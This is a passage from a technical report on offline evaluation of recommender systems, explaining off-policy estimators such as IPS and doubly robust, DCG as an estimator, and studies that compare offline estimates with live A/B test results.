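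Liu is more favourable to sampling. In the comparison of 52 recommenders, samples of 50 or 100 could closely reproduce the full ranking's order, and small samples were less sensitive to popularity bias. But the right way to draw the sample differed between datasets, and an evaluator can identify it only by also doing the full ranking. Full ranking may be faster than people assume. Hidasi and Czapp produced 887,369 lists over 172,756 items in 205 seconds on one graphics processor. If the data are still too large, they recommend sampling users instead of items.

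Researchers also commonly drop users with few interactions, who are hard to predict. Activity filters were among the few kinds of data preparation that dominated in the 517 papers Mancino and colleagues reviewed. In *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, Winter (2025) applied thresholds from 5 to 100 interactions to five datasets, which left as few as 2% of users in some of them. Older types of algorithm scored higher when Winter both trained and tested them on the filtered data, but most of that gain disappeared when the test included all users.

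When a policy is meant to help the public, this filter can remove the people the evaluator promised to protect. A test on the heaviest users does not match a plan that covers everyone who opens the app weekly. Reporting user counts before and after filtering, along with separate scores for light and heavy users, shows the mismatch.

### Do ordinary logs put models in the right order?

All these problems would matter less if models that do well on ordinary logs also did well on fuller data. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) tested this in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, using 45 models and two datasets. Each dataset combines an ordinary, *sparse* log with a smaller but much more complete, *dense* set of reactions. For MovieLens, the dense set is the 51 people's judgments described above. For KuaiRec, from Kuaishou, it records how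 long 1,411 users watched 3,327 videos and covers 99.6% of all possible user-video pairs.

The researchers ranked the models by nDCG on each part and compared the two orders. In the sparse test, they varied which items the models had to rank, how long the list was, and how strong a reaction had to be to count as relevant. The table gives τ for some combinations. The MovieLens rows use sparse lists of 100 and the KuaiRec rows use sparse lists of 20.

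| Dense target | Reaction that counts in the sparse test | All items | 1,000 random items | 1,000 items, popular ones likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens: "very interested", top 10 | Rating of 3 or more | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| MovieLens: "very interested", top 100 | Rating of 3 or more | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| KuaiRec: watched twice through, top 10 | Watched twice through | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
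| KuaiRec: watched twice through, top 10 | Watched at least 85% | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.49 |

No design was best in every case. Favouring popular items in the sample gave the best agreement for short MovieLens lists and the worst for long ones. The highest correlation was 0.43, at which two models keep their order about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On KuaiRec every correlation was negative, from −0.17 to −0.59, so the sparse test tended to rank the worse model higher. The two models that did best on the dense MovieLens data ranked only 40th and 38th under the sparse design that agreed best with that target.

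The KuaiRec result may be unusually bad. Its data had no usable time order, so Parajuli and colleagues had to hold out interactions at random, and some of the models treated watch time as a rating. The researchers did not test how much either factor contributed. The positive MovieLens result may be too favourable, because the method used to construct the dense data emphasises popular films. Dense data also don't show whether users benefit, since someone can watch a video twice and regret it. Still, if sparse logs can misorder models this badly when the target is simply what people watch or want to watch, a moderately lower score is a poor reason to reject a policy with a different aim.

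### Where held-out data remain useful

Testing on held-out data is a good way to find broken models. A policy that does worse than random order, gives everyone the same list or recommends deleted posts probably has a bug. An even simpler check for a formula with a new survey term is to set that term's weight to zero, which should reproduce the old rankings exactly.

Held-out data can also test the predictions that go into the formula. It can show how accurately the model predicts replies, though not how much weight replies deserve. It can also show whether the model's predicted survey answers match real answers it has not seen, at least for the kinds of items that people were shown.

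Held-out data may be most valuable to a reformer for examining the recommended lists themselves, without using the recorded reactions. The evaluator takes a sample of past visits, has both policies rank the items that were available at each one, and compares the resulting lists. The evaluator doesn't have to guess how anyone would have reacted to a post they never saw. The comparison can cover the variety of topics or sources, the share of attention that goes to small creators, and the amount of content with a given label, such as hostile or misleading. Ghasemian and colleagues' study of reordered YouTube suggestions was an audit of this kind. *When Category Means Move* warns that ranking by category can concentrate exposure on the most engaging content, at the expense of less popular creators, and an audit would show that before release.

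Position matters in such an audit. In the three-post example, both policies show one political argument among the three posts, so a simple count is the same for both. Weighting each post by its credit in the DCG formula gives the argument 47% of the exposure under the old policy (1.000/2.131) and 23% under the new one (0.500/2.131). These credits only roughly model attention, so a platform that has data on how often people look at each position should use that instead.

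The audit also needs a record of the items that the old policy considered and rejected. At Kuaishou, where successive stages cut 8,000 videos to 6, a log of the final 6 would only let the new policy reorder the old one's picks. A log from an earlier stage lets it select videos that the old policy rejected. Even then, the result describes only what the new policy would offer on those visits. If people scroll further or follow different accounts under the new ranking, the mix of posts they see will change again.

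## Estimating a new policy's results from old logs

An audit of recommended lists shows what a candidate policy would offer people, but not how they would respond. *Off-policy evaluation* uses rewards collected under the logging policy to estimate the average reward the candidate policy would have earned. It gives more weight to showings that the candidate policy would have made more often than the logging policy did, and less weight to those it would have made less often.

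### Re-weighting the log

In the simplest case, a policy shows one item per visit. Each record holds the context $x$ (the user and the circumstances of the visit), the item $a$, the reward $r$ and the *propensity* $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, which is the probability with which the logging policy showed that item in that context. If $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the candidate policy would show it, the *inverse propensity score* (IPS) estimate of the candidate's average reward is

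$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

The ratio of the two probabilities is the record's weight. To see why the estimate is right on average, take one context and write $q(x,a)$ for the average reward that item $a$ earns there. The logging policy shows each item with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, so the expected value of a weighted reward is

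$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,q(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)$$

The propensities cancel, which leaves the candidate policy's average reward. This only works if the recorded propensities are correct. It also requires *support*, which means the logging policy must sometimes have shown everything the candidate policy would show, because items it never showed are missing from the sum on the left. Under these conditions the estimator is *unbiased*, meaning right on average, though any single estimate can be far off.

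Suppose a log holds 1,000 showings of two items, and every user answers whether the item was "worth my time". The reward is 1 if the user says it was.

| Item | Showings | "Yes" answers | Logging propensity | Candidate probability | Weight | Weighted "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 |
| B | 200 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 150 |

The estimate for the candidate policy is 190/1,000 = 0.19, against 130/1,000 = 0.13 for the old policy. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 0.03 to 0.09.

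Unequal weights make the log less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800\times 0.5^2 + 200\times 3^2} = 500$$

The 1,000 weighted records give about as precise an estimate as 500 records collected under the candidate policy. If the logging policy had shown B only 1% of the time, each of the 10 showings of B would have a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would be about 28. Every "yes" to B would then add 0.06 to the estimate. The estimate would be 0.10 with one "yes" and 0.28 with four, although the true value is still 0.19. About a quarter of such logs would contain at most one "yes" to B.

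Survey rewards make this worse. At the 0.6% response rate mentioned earlier, a million showings yield only 6,000 answers, and weights like those in the table would reduce them to the equivalent of 3,000.

### Where the propensities come from

Many recommenders always put the highest-scoring item first, so every propensity is 1 or 0 and the log cannot be used to estimate the result of any other choice. Platforms that want to use off-policy evaluation therefore need to add some randomness. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the common arrangement, in which a separate randomised policy collects the data while the normal policy serves most users.

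If nobody recorded the propensities, the evaluator can train a model to estimate them. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) did this for a public music-listening dataset in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, and they note that estimated propensities introduce bias. In the two-item example, estimating B's propensity as 0.1 instead of 0.2 would double its weight to 6 and raise the policy's estimated value from 0.19 to 0.34.

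Missing support, where the candidate policy shows items that the old policy never did, biases an estimate rather than just making it noisy as low propensities do. Suppose the candidate policy would show A 40% of the time, B 40% and a new item C 20%. The log has no record of C, so IPS gives (80 × 0.5 + 50 × 2)/1,000 = 0.14, which is correct only if nobody would find C worth their time. Wang and colleagues show that the estimate falls short by exactly the reward that the new items would have earned. Since C would be shown 20% of the time, the true value could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34. The bottom of that range is above the old policy's 0.13, but by less than the sampling error.

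The effective sample size does not reveal this problem. It is 640, higher than the original 500, even though the log contains no information about a fifth of the recommendations. The average weight is a better guide because it should be close to 1 when the propensities are correct and support is complete. Here it is 0.8, and it would be 1.6 if B's propensity were recorded wrongly.

### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

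The noise in IPS comes mostly from large weights, which can be reduced in several ways. The crudest is *clipping*, which caps every weight at a chosen maximum. When B's propensity is 1%, a cap of 10 raises the effective sample size from 28 to about 215. But it lowers the expected estimate from 0.19 to 0.065, below the old policy's 0.10, so a policy nearly twice as good would look worse. Clipping removes reward mainly from items that the old policy rarely showed, so it is especially risky when testing an objective that promotes such items.

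*Self-normalisation* divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records. This corrects for chance variation in how often each item appears in the log. If the logging policy had by chance shown B 220 times instead of 200, with the same satisfaction rates, IPS would give 0.204 and the self-normalised estimate would be 0.194, closer to the true 0.19. Knyazev, Bellini and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalized Position-Based Model* that the method has some bias in finite samples, which disappears as the log grows. Self-normalisation can also hide missing support. In the example with item C, it gives 140/800 = 0.175, which amounts to assuming that C would do as well as the candidate policy's other recommendations.

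The *direct method* doesn't use propensities, but trains a model to predict the reward of each item in each context and averages the predictions over the items that the candidate policy would show. Its estimates vary little from one log to another, but any error in the model can bias them. If the model predicts 0.10 for A but only 0.15 for B (the true rate is 0.25), the estimate is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13, which hides the whole improvement. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out that such errors are likely because the model is fitted without regard to the candidate policy, so it may be accurate mainly for items that the candidate would not show.

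The *doubly robust* estimator, which Dudík and colleagues brought to this problem from statistics, starts from the model's predictions $\hat r$ and uses the weighted log to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\bigl(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

In the example, the model predicts 30 "yes" answers from the 200 showings of B, and the log has 50. The 20 extra answers, each with a weight of 3, add 0.06 to the direct estimate of 0.13, giving the correct value of 0.19. The estimator would also give 0.19 if the model were right and the propensity wrong, because the model would then predict all 50 answers and leave no difference to weight. The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of the two has to be correct. If both are wrong, the estimate is wrong too. For example,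 a prediction of 0.15 and a recorded propensity of 0.1 give 0.25.

The doubly robust estimator usually varies less than IPS, but the gain can be modest for yes-or-no rewards. For a candidate policy that always shows B, when B's propensity in the logs is 1%, Dudík and colleagues' variance formulas imply that about three quarters of the variance of IPS comes from the randomness of individual answers. A model of average satisfaction can't remove that randomness, so even a perfect model would cut the variance by only about a quarter.

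Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets where the right answers were known. To imitate a log, they hid all but one randomly chosen outcome per example, and they repeated this 500 times. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had less variance. The direct method had a much larger bias.

The Open Bandit data let evaluators check such estimates against results from real customers. ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion store, showed people lists of three items under two policies. One chose items at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, which shows an item more often the more likely it is to be the best. An evaluator can estimate the second policy's result from the first policy's log and then compare the estimate with the second policy's actual result. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) did this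 for the men's campaign. It used meta-analysis to combine the self-normalised and doubly robust estimates with a third variant of IPS, which gave an interval around the true value that was 47% as wide as the best single estimator's. The gains were smaller in the other campaigns. The direct method gave a visibly biased estimate with a misleadingly narrow interval.

This is encouraging, but a random logging policy gives every item plenty of support. Estimation is much harder from a production log with a little randomness added.

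### From one item to a ranked list

A feed shows an ordered list, often called a *slate*. Treating each possible list as a single item is correct in principle but impractical. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose and order 10 posts from a pool of 100, so the exact list the candidate policy would show is almost never in the log. Evaluating whole sessions, as Matveev and colleagues do, raises a similar problem because the weights of successive recommendations multiply. If the candidate policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to make each of ten choices, the combined weight is 1,024.

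Estimators for slates therefore make assumptions about how people respond to lists. Kang (2026), in *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation*, sorts them by these assumptions. Some treat the response at each position as independent of the responses at other positions. Cascade estimators assume that people read from the top, so the response to an item can depend only on that item and those above it. Others let the pattern of dependence vary with the context. A separate family for very large catalogues groups similar items and computes weights for the groups. This avoids assumptions about reading behaviour but requires a sensible grouping.

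The two most widely used models are the *item-position model* and the *position-based model*. The item-position model assumes that responses at different positions are independent, and estimates how an item would perform in first place only from visits where it was in first place. The position-based model also assumes that the chance of a click is the item's appeal multiplied by the chance that the user looks at that position, so a click in third place helps predict what would happen in first place.

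Suppose the logging policy put the housing explainer from the earlier example first on 5% of visits and third on the rest, while the candidate policy would always put it first. Everyone looks at the first position and 30% look at the third. The item-position estimator uses only the visits where the explainer came first, with a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. The position-based estimator uses all the visits, with a weight of 1/(0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 3, so it is much less noisy. But if the evaluator wrongly believes that 60% of people look at the third position, the weight falls to 1.6 and the estimate is 46% too low.

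Knyazev and colleagues seek a compromise with an estimator that learns how much weight to give clicks from each position, by minimising an approximate bound on the total error. An earlier estimator, INTERPOL, pools clicks only from nearby positions. The user of the new estimator has to specify how wrong the viewing probabilities might be, though apparently this setting doesn't need careful tuning. In their experiments, the new estimator was more accurate than the alternatives across a wide range of logging policies, amounts of data and errors in the viewing probabilities.

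### DCG as an off-policy estimator

Discounted cumulative gain, the score from the previous section, looks like an arbitrary way to reward good rankings. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2024), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, show that a version of it is an unbiased estimate of live reward under five assumptions:

1. *Independence across visits.* The reward in one visit does not depend on what the system showed in other visits.
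2. *Position-based viewing.* Whether a user views an item depends only on its position.
3. *Independence across positions.* An item's reward does not depend on the other items in the list.
4. *The examination hypothesis.* The probability of a reward is the item's quality for that user multiplied by the probability that the user views it.
5. *Full support.* Any item that the candidate policy would expose to a user had some chance of exposure under the logging policy in the same context.

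Write $v(k)$ for the probability that a user views position $k$. By the examination hypothesis, dividing a logged reward by $v$ at the item's old position gives an estimate of its quality. Multiplying this by $v$ at the new position gives the expected reward under the candidate policy. Because items and visits are independent, the evaluator can simply add up the rewards in each of the $N$ visits and take the average:

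$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{visits}}\;\sum_{i} r_i\,\frac{v(\text{new position of item } i)}{v(\text{old position of item } i)}$$

This is IPS with viewing probabilities in place of showing probabilities. It becomes the textbook DCG if $v(k)=1/\log_2(k+1)$ and the label for each item already measures its quality. Jeunen and colleagues consider both conditions unlikely in real systems, so the textbook score is biased even when all five assumptions hold.

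Dividing by the old position's viewing probability matters a lot for a new objective. With the logarithmic curve, a "yes" to the explainer in third place counts double if the candidate policy moves it to first place (1.000/0.500), to make up for the users who never scrolled that far. This removes part of the advantage the old policy has from being evaluated on its own logs, as long as some users reached the explainer.

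The first and third assumptions are a problem for people trying to reform recommenders. A policy meant to change people's habits violates independence across visits if it succeeds. A policy meant to provide variety violates independence across positions, because the value of a fourth article on the same subject depends on the other three. Jeunen and colleagues discuss ways to relax each assumption, but dropping independence across visits, for example, requires reinforcement-learning methods, which multiply weights together.

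### Why normalising can favour the other system

Most researchers report nDCG, which divides each user's DCG by the best possible score for that user. This division cannot change which system scores higher for a single user, but it can change which has the higher average over several users. Suppose user 1 has one relevant item and user 2 has three. System X ranks user 1's item first but finds only one of user 2's items, which it ranks second. System Y misses user 1's item but ranks all three of user 2's at the top. With the standard logarithmic discount, Y has the higher average DCG, but X has the higher average nDCG.

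| System | User 1: DCG (nDCG) | User 2: DCG (nDCG) | Mean DCG | Mean nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.63 (0.30) | 0.82 | **0.65** |
| Y | 0.00 (0.00) | 2.13 (1.00) | **1.07** | 0.50 |

DCG ranks Y higher, while nDCG ranks X higher. Jeunen and colleagues use a similar counterexample to prove that the two metrics can order policies differently, and they advise against using nDCG to choose between policies. They also object to nDCG because the best possible ranking is unknown when the log covers only part of what a user would like.

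They are right if the aim is to maximise total reward. But an evaluator might want a user with one relevant item to count as much as a user with three, and so prefer X. Their advice for people worried about outliers also applies here, which is to choose the live measure first and then derive an offline estimator for it. Equal treatment of users should be a choice stated in the written plan, rather than an accidental result of using a customary formula.

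### How DCG did against live results

Jeunen and colleagues also compared the scores with a week of live test results from more than 40 million users of a short-video platform. The platform has a main feed and a second feed of similar videos that opens when a user taps a video. For each day, they computed the average live reward and the offline scores, then correlated the two series. The table shows the correlations for the candidate policy. Explicit rewards are actions such as likes, and implicit rewards are signals such as watching to the end. "Corrected DCG" uses viewing probabilities estimated from the platform's data and divides rewards by them.

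| Feed and reward | Textbook DCG | Corrected DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main feed, explicit | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.80 |
| Main feed, implicit | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.32 |
| Second feed, explicit | 0.28 | 0.49 | −0.34 |
| Second feed, implicit | 0.55 | 0.88 | −0.77 |

For the logging policy, the correlations of corrected DCG ranged from 0.70 to 0.98. The poor result for implicit rewards on the main feed may be due to a broken assumption. Tapping a video takes the user out of the main feed, so whether someone finishes one video depends on the others around it.

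Jeunen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the negative correlations of nDCG. In a long session, a user finds more to like, which raises DCG, but the ranking can also fall further short of the ideal order, which lowers nDCG.

Each of these correlations uses at most seven daily values, and only two of the four for corrected DCG are statistically significant. They also measure only whether a score tracks day-to-day changes in one policy's live results. Someone choosing between policies needs to know whether a difference in their scores predicts a difference in their live results.

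Jeunen and colleagues took 20 cases in which the live test had found a clear improvement (four rewards on each of five days). Every version of DCG and nDCG got the direction right in all 20. DCG detected the improvements with more statistical confidence than nDCG over a wide range of clipping levels, but not when the weights had no cap. Because the candidate policy was better in all 20 cases, a score that always favoured the newer policy would also have been right every time. The test therefore gives little evidence of how often the method would approve a harmful policy.

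### When the new policy brings in new items

A new objective often requires a new candidate generator, because a ranker can't promote local journalism if the generator doesn't supply any. Missing support is then common, and even the doubly robust estimator has to rely on its reward model for the new items. Wang and colleagues propose two ways to make better use of the log. The *intersection* method evaluates the new policy as if it could choose only from items that both generators supply. The *proxy* method groups each new item with similar old ones and uses their rewards in place of the new item's.

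In the example with item C, the intersection method gives 0.175. The proxy method gives 0.19 if the evaluator groups C with B and 0.16 if the evaluator groups C with A, so half of the estimated improvement in this small example depends on the choice of group. Wang and colleagues report that it has less bias than standard estimators on synthetic and benchmark data, with similar or lower variance. But no grouping will help much if the new items are unlike anything in the log, which may be the reason for promoting them.

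*CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) takes the opposite approach and penalises policies that rely on poorly supported items. It computes a *support burden*, the expected squared weight, from the two policies' probabilities for all items, including those that never appear in the log. In the original two-item example, the burden is 0.4²/0.8 + 0.6²/0.2 = 2, and dividing the 1,000 records by 2 gives the effective sample size of 500. For item C the burden is infinite. CASP then subtracts a multiple of each policy's burden from its doubly robust estimate and picks the policy with the highest result.

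Chapagain tried this on MovieLens film ratings, with an invented two-stage recommender supplying the propensities.

| Selection rule | Estimated value | Support burden | Effective sample size | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest doubly robust estimate | 0.888 | 6.58 × 10⁸ | 352 | 78.8 |
| CASP | 0.831 | 39.6 | 213 | 78.3 |

The policies with the highest estimates made about 65% of their choices outside the log's support, while the policies CASP picked made almost none. The unsupported policies would have looked safer to an evaluator who checked only effective sample size and the largest weight. The exact size of the unsupported policies' burden means little, because it depends on the value (10⁻⁹) that Chapagain substitutes for a propensity of zero.

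The study cannot show that CASP picks better policies for real users, because the log is partly synthetic. In simulations, where the true values were known, another method's policies were slightly better on average than CASP's (0.722 against 0.715). Penalising weak support also puts policies that differ from the current system at a disadvantage. If a new public-interest objective incurs a large penalty, collecting some randomised data on the missing items is a better response than dropping the objective.

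### Rows of carousels

Streaming services arrange recommendations in *carousels*, stacked rows that the user can swipe sideways. Off-policy estimators for slates assume a single list displayed in full. Kang finds no estimator designed for carousels and proposes either collapsing the page into the one list that the user most likely considered or treating it as a slate made of smaller slates.

There is also evidence that the examination hypothesis fails there. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) analysed eye-tracking recordings of 87 people choosing films on 2,375 screens, which made it possible to separate looking from clicking. Each screen had ten rows of 15 films, with five films per row visible at a time. In the second column, people clicked on 3.9% of the films they looked at in the first row (74 of 1,880) but only 1.3% in the sixth (16 of 1,226).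 In the third column, the rates were 3.3% and 1.5%. The other three visible columns showed no significant difference.

The rows were in random order, so films in the sixth row should have been about as appealing as those in the first. A position-based estimator corrects only for whether users looked at an item. If it used second-column clicks from the first row to predict those in the sixth, it would overstate them threefold. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest, because all participants saw the same 30 screens, and 30 random orders may not balance the films' appeal.

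Attention also had a second peak at the top right instead of fading steadily from the top left, and after a swipe it was strongest on the right-hand side. Users looked at the first row's title on only 26% of screens, but at its first film on 91%. Kang and colleagues conclude that carousel metrics need a different discount from the one used for lists. Their data come from one layout and one task, so a platform should measure viewing on its own pages.

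### Checks before trusting an estimate

Two problems that the formulas above don't show can make an estimate wrong. One is that platforms often change a ranking after the policy produces it, for example to insert sponsored items or limit the number of items per seller. *Unbiased offline evaluation for learning to rank with business rules* finds that such rules impair off-policy estimates, partly because they change the probability of each item appearing in each position. The propensities must therefore be calculated for the final ranking shown to users.

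The other problem is that conditions change over time. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) point out that standard estimators give a policy's value for the period when the log was collected, while the evaluator wants to know its value next month. Their estimator gives weight to past records that share features with the target date, such as the day of the week or the season, and uses a reward model to account for the remaining differences. This helps with recurring patterns, but not with events that have no precedent in the log.

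The evaluator can run all of the following checks before any user sees the candidate policy.

| Check | How to do it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Propensities | Average the weights before any clipping or normalising | The average is clearly different from 1 |
| Support | Run the candidate policy on logged visits and count the recommendations that the logging policy could not have made | The verdict changes when those items earn nothing instead of the average |
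| Concentration | Compute the effective sample size and the share of the estimate that comes from the ten largest weights | Fewer effective records than the smallest effect that matters requires |
| Clipping | Repeat the estimate with several caps | The better policy depends on the cap |
| Choice of estimator | Compare the IPS, self-normalised, direct and doubly robust estimates | They differ by more than their confidence intervals allow |
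| Viewing probabilities | Repeat with a steeper and a flatter curve | The better policy depends on the curve |
| Groups | Compute the effective sample size for every group that has its own limit on harm | A group has too few effective records to detect a breach |
| Time | Estimate the improvement separately for each week | One unusual week accounts for most of it |
| Known result | Use the log to estimate an earlier policy that has already had a live test | The interval misses the live result |

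## How often offline results match live results

An evaluator with records of many past A/B tests can repeat the last of those checks for each test and count how often the offline method was right. Several research groups have done this, some with held-out scores and some with re-weighted logs. In some of their comparisons, the offline ranking contradicted the live one. In the best case, the offline method ordered about four in five pairs of systems correctly. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, calls the weak or missing correlation between offline and live comparisons an open challenge.

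### Held-out scores against live clicks

In *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014), Garcin, Faltings and colleagues tested several recommenders on a Swiss news site. Recommending the most popular stories performed best offline but worst live. Context trees, which profile readers during the visit, performed best live and raised the click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click, by up to 35%.

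Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015) explain the reversal in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*. Popular stories score well on a log because many people read them, but most of those people would have found them anyway. Suppose that, of every 100 readers, 30 open the day's top story without a recommendation and 32 open it with one. For a story on pension rules, a recommendation raises the number from 1 to 6. The top story scores far higher on the log, with 30 readers to the pension story's 1, but recommending it gains only two readers, while recommending the pension story gains five.

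Other early comparisons were mixed. In *A Comparative Analysis of Offline and Online Evaluations*, Beel, Gipp and colleagues (2013) found that offline and online results often contradicted each other in a research-paper recommender. In *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms*, Stella, Rossetti and Zanker (2016) used the same participants for both tests, which rules out differences between groups of users, and concluded that the rankings clearly contradicted each other. In *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, Peska and Vojtas (2020) describe that study more favourably, saying it found similar rankings with some exceptions. They also mention a 2017 job recommendation contest in which most teams did about as well live as they had offline.

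Peska and Vojtas scored 800 recommender variants offline at a Czech travel agency, chose 12 that were among the best or worst on some measure, and tested those live for a month on 4,287 users. Two of the 12 had practically the same offline accuracy, with an nDCG of 0.21 over the top 100 tours. Among users who had viewed up to five tours, one had the highest click-through rate of the 12 (1.12%) and the other had the lowest (0.56%). The two variants combined users' past visits differently, and only the better one could recommend tours the user had already viewed. Peska and Vojtas suspect the second difference caused the gap.

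The agreement also depended on how many tours a user had viewed. Offline accuracy correlated positively with live clicks for people who had viewed only a few tours, but negatively for those who had viewed 16 or more, perhaps because they had already seen the obvious choices. An average over all users would not have shown this difference.

The researchers then trained a regression to predict live results from the offline scores. Its predictions agreed moderately with results left out of its training data (τ of about 0.4), so they used it to pick new variants from the original 800. In a second live test, the variant picked for clicks had a click-through rate of 0.69%, against 0.64% for the previous winner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first live test was also noisy. It had 928 clicks, or about 77 per recommender, so two equally good recommenders would typically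 differ by about 16% by chance.

### Re-weighted logs against A/B tests

The largest published comparison of off-policy estimates with A/B tests among these studies is *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, from the online advertising company Criteo. For each of 39 past tests, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) used the control group's log to estimate the new policy's effect on a click-based measure, then compared the estimate with the live effect. They used four estimators, all of which capped the weights at 100.

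| Estimator | Correlation with live effects | Positive verdicts that were right | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped IPS | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Clipped and self-normalised | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Self-normalised within groups of similar visits | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Self-normalised for each visit | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Clipping caused most of the trouble. In one test, keeping the noise acceptable required a cap below about 100, but guaranteeing an acceptably small bias required a cap above 10²³. Self-normalising the clipped weights helps, but it can fail when a policy mainly changes what one group sees. Gilotte and colleagues give an example in which a tenth of customers are registered and earn a shop 10 each, while the rest earn it 1 each. A new policy raises earnings from registered customers to 12 each, so the average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If clipping removes 30% of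 the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the self-normalised estimate is (0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1)/(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 1.8. This is below 1.9, so the better policy looks worse. Normalising within each group avoids this error, and evaluators should do this when a policy targets a minority of users.

Even the best estimator had a correlation of only 0.49 with live effects, which explains about a quarter of their variation, and nearly half of its positive predictions were wrong. Gilotte and colleagues are less concerned about these false positives than about missed improvements, because a live test soon reveals a false positive, whereas nobody tests an idea that the offline estimate has rejected. This is reasonable for product recommendations, but false positives are more serious when a bad policy could hurt people, because the live test that reveals them exposes users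 to the policy.

Offline results matched live results somewhat better at Spotify. Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, ran 12 systems live in the summer of 2018, with more than 40 million recommendations each. The reward was whether a user who saw a playlist streamed at least one of its tracks for 30 seconds. They tried to reproduce from logs how the systems ranked live.

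| Estimator and log | Pairs in the right order, out of 66 | τ | Live rank of the system it put first |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS, cap of 100, production log | 44 | 0.33 | 9th |
| IPS, cap of 1,000,000, production log | 47 | 0.42 | 9th |
| Self-normalised, cap of 100,000, production log | 54 | 0.64 | 2nd |
| IPS, small log of randomly ordered pages | 46 | 0.39 | 6th |

The estimator with the lowest cap was the least accurate but looked very precise, with most pairs of systems appearing significantly different. The self-normalised estimator had wide intervals that correctly left several systems as possible winners. The log of random pages should have been the least biased, but it covered only 6,285 sessions.

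The 0.64 overstates what an evaluator could have expected in advance, because choosing the best row of such a table requires the live results. The setting was also favourable, as Gruson and colleagues acknowledge, because the page drew on only about 200 playlists plus the user's recent listening. Jeunen and colleagues' correlations from the short-video platform, described in the previous section, varied just as widely across feeds and rewards.

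Offline scores can also miss differences that appear in live tests. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) describes two versions of a Spotify ranking model that performed similarly on offline measures. One was trained to keep its representation of a track separate from the listener and the session. In a two-week test with millions of users, that version produced 0.75% more streams and 0.61% fewer skips than the other, gains of the same order as those from Spotify's last complete rebuild of the ranker.

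### Choosing a metric by its live record

Some offline metrics predict live results better than others, so a platform can choose among them by how well they have matched past live results. Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, tested this approach on five commercial recommenders, four for shops or suppliers and one for a video service. Each ran five models live for 18 days. They changed recall in two ways. The model could use only a user's earlier choices to predict each choice, and a correct prediction of item $i$ counted in proportion to $p(i)^{-\beta}$, where $p(i)$ is the item's popularity. With β = 0.3, correctly predicting an item counts about four times as much as correctly predicting one that is 100 times as popular.

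The best version of the new metric, with β = 0.3, picked the live winner 34% of the time. Ordinary recall did so 13% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing among five models. The two metrics succeeded in 24 and 9 of 70 comparisons, covering five recommenders at 14 list lengths each, and results for different list lengths on the same recommender are far from independent. Kasalický and colleagues also chose β = 0.3 from 21 values using the same live results. The study is therefore decent evidence against ordinary recall but weak evidence for that value of β.

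Running many models live is expensive, so Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, used a single model to test several policies at the German online retailer OTTO. They trained it to predict both clicks and orders, randomly varying the weights on the two goals and giving the model those weights as an input. Changing that input after training changes the trade-off between clicks and orders, so the model could serve a different policy to each of five user groups. The live test ran for two weeks and covered 26.5 million impressions.

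Their new offline metric, *order density*, is the share of held-out clicks ranked in the model's top 20 that led to an order. The table shows how live outcomes changed for each 1% increase in an offline metric.

| Offline metric | Live outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
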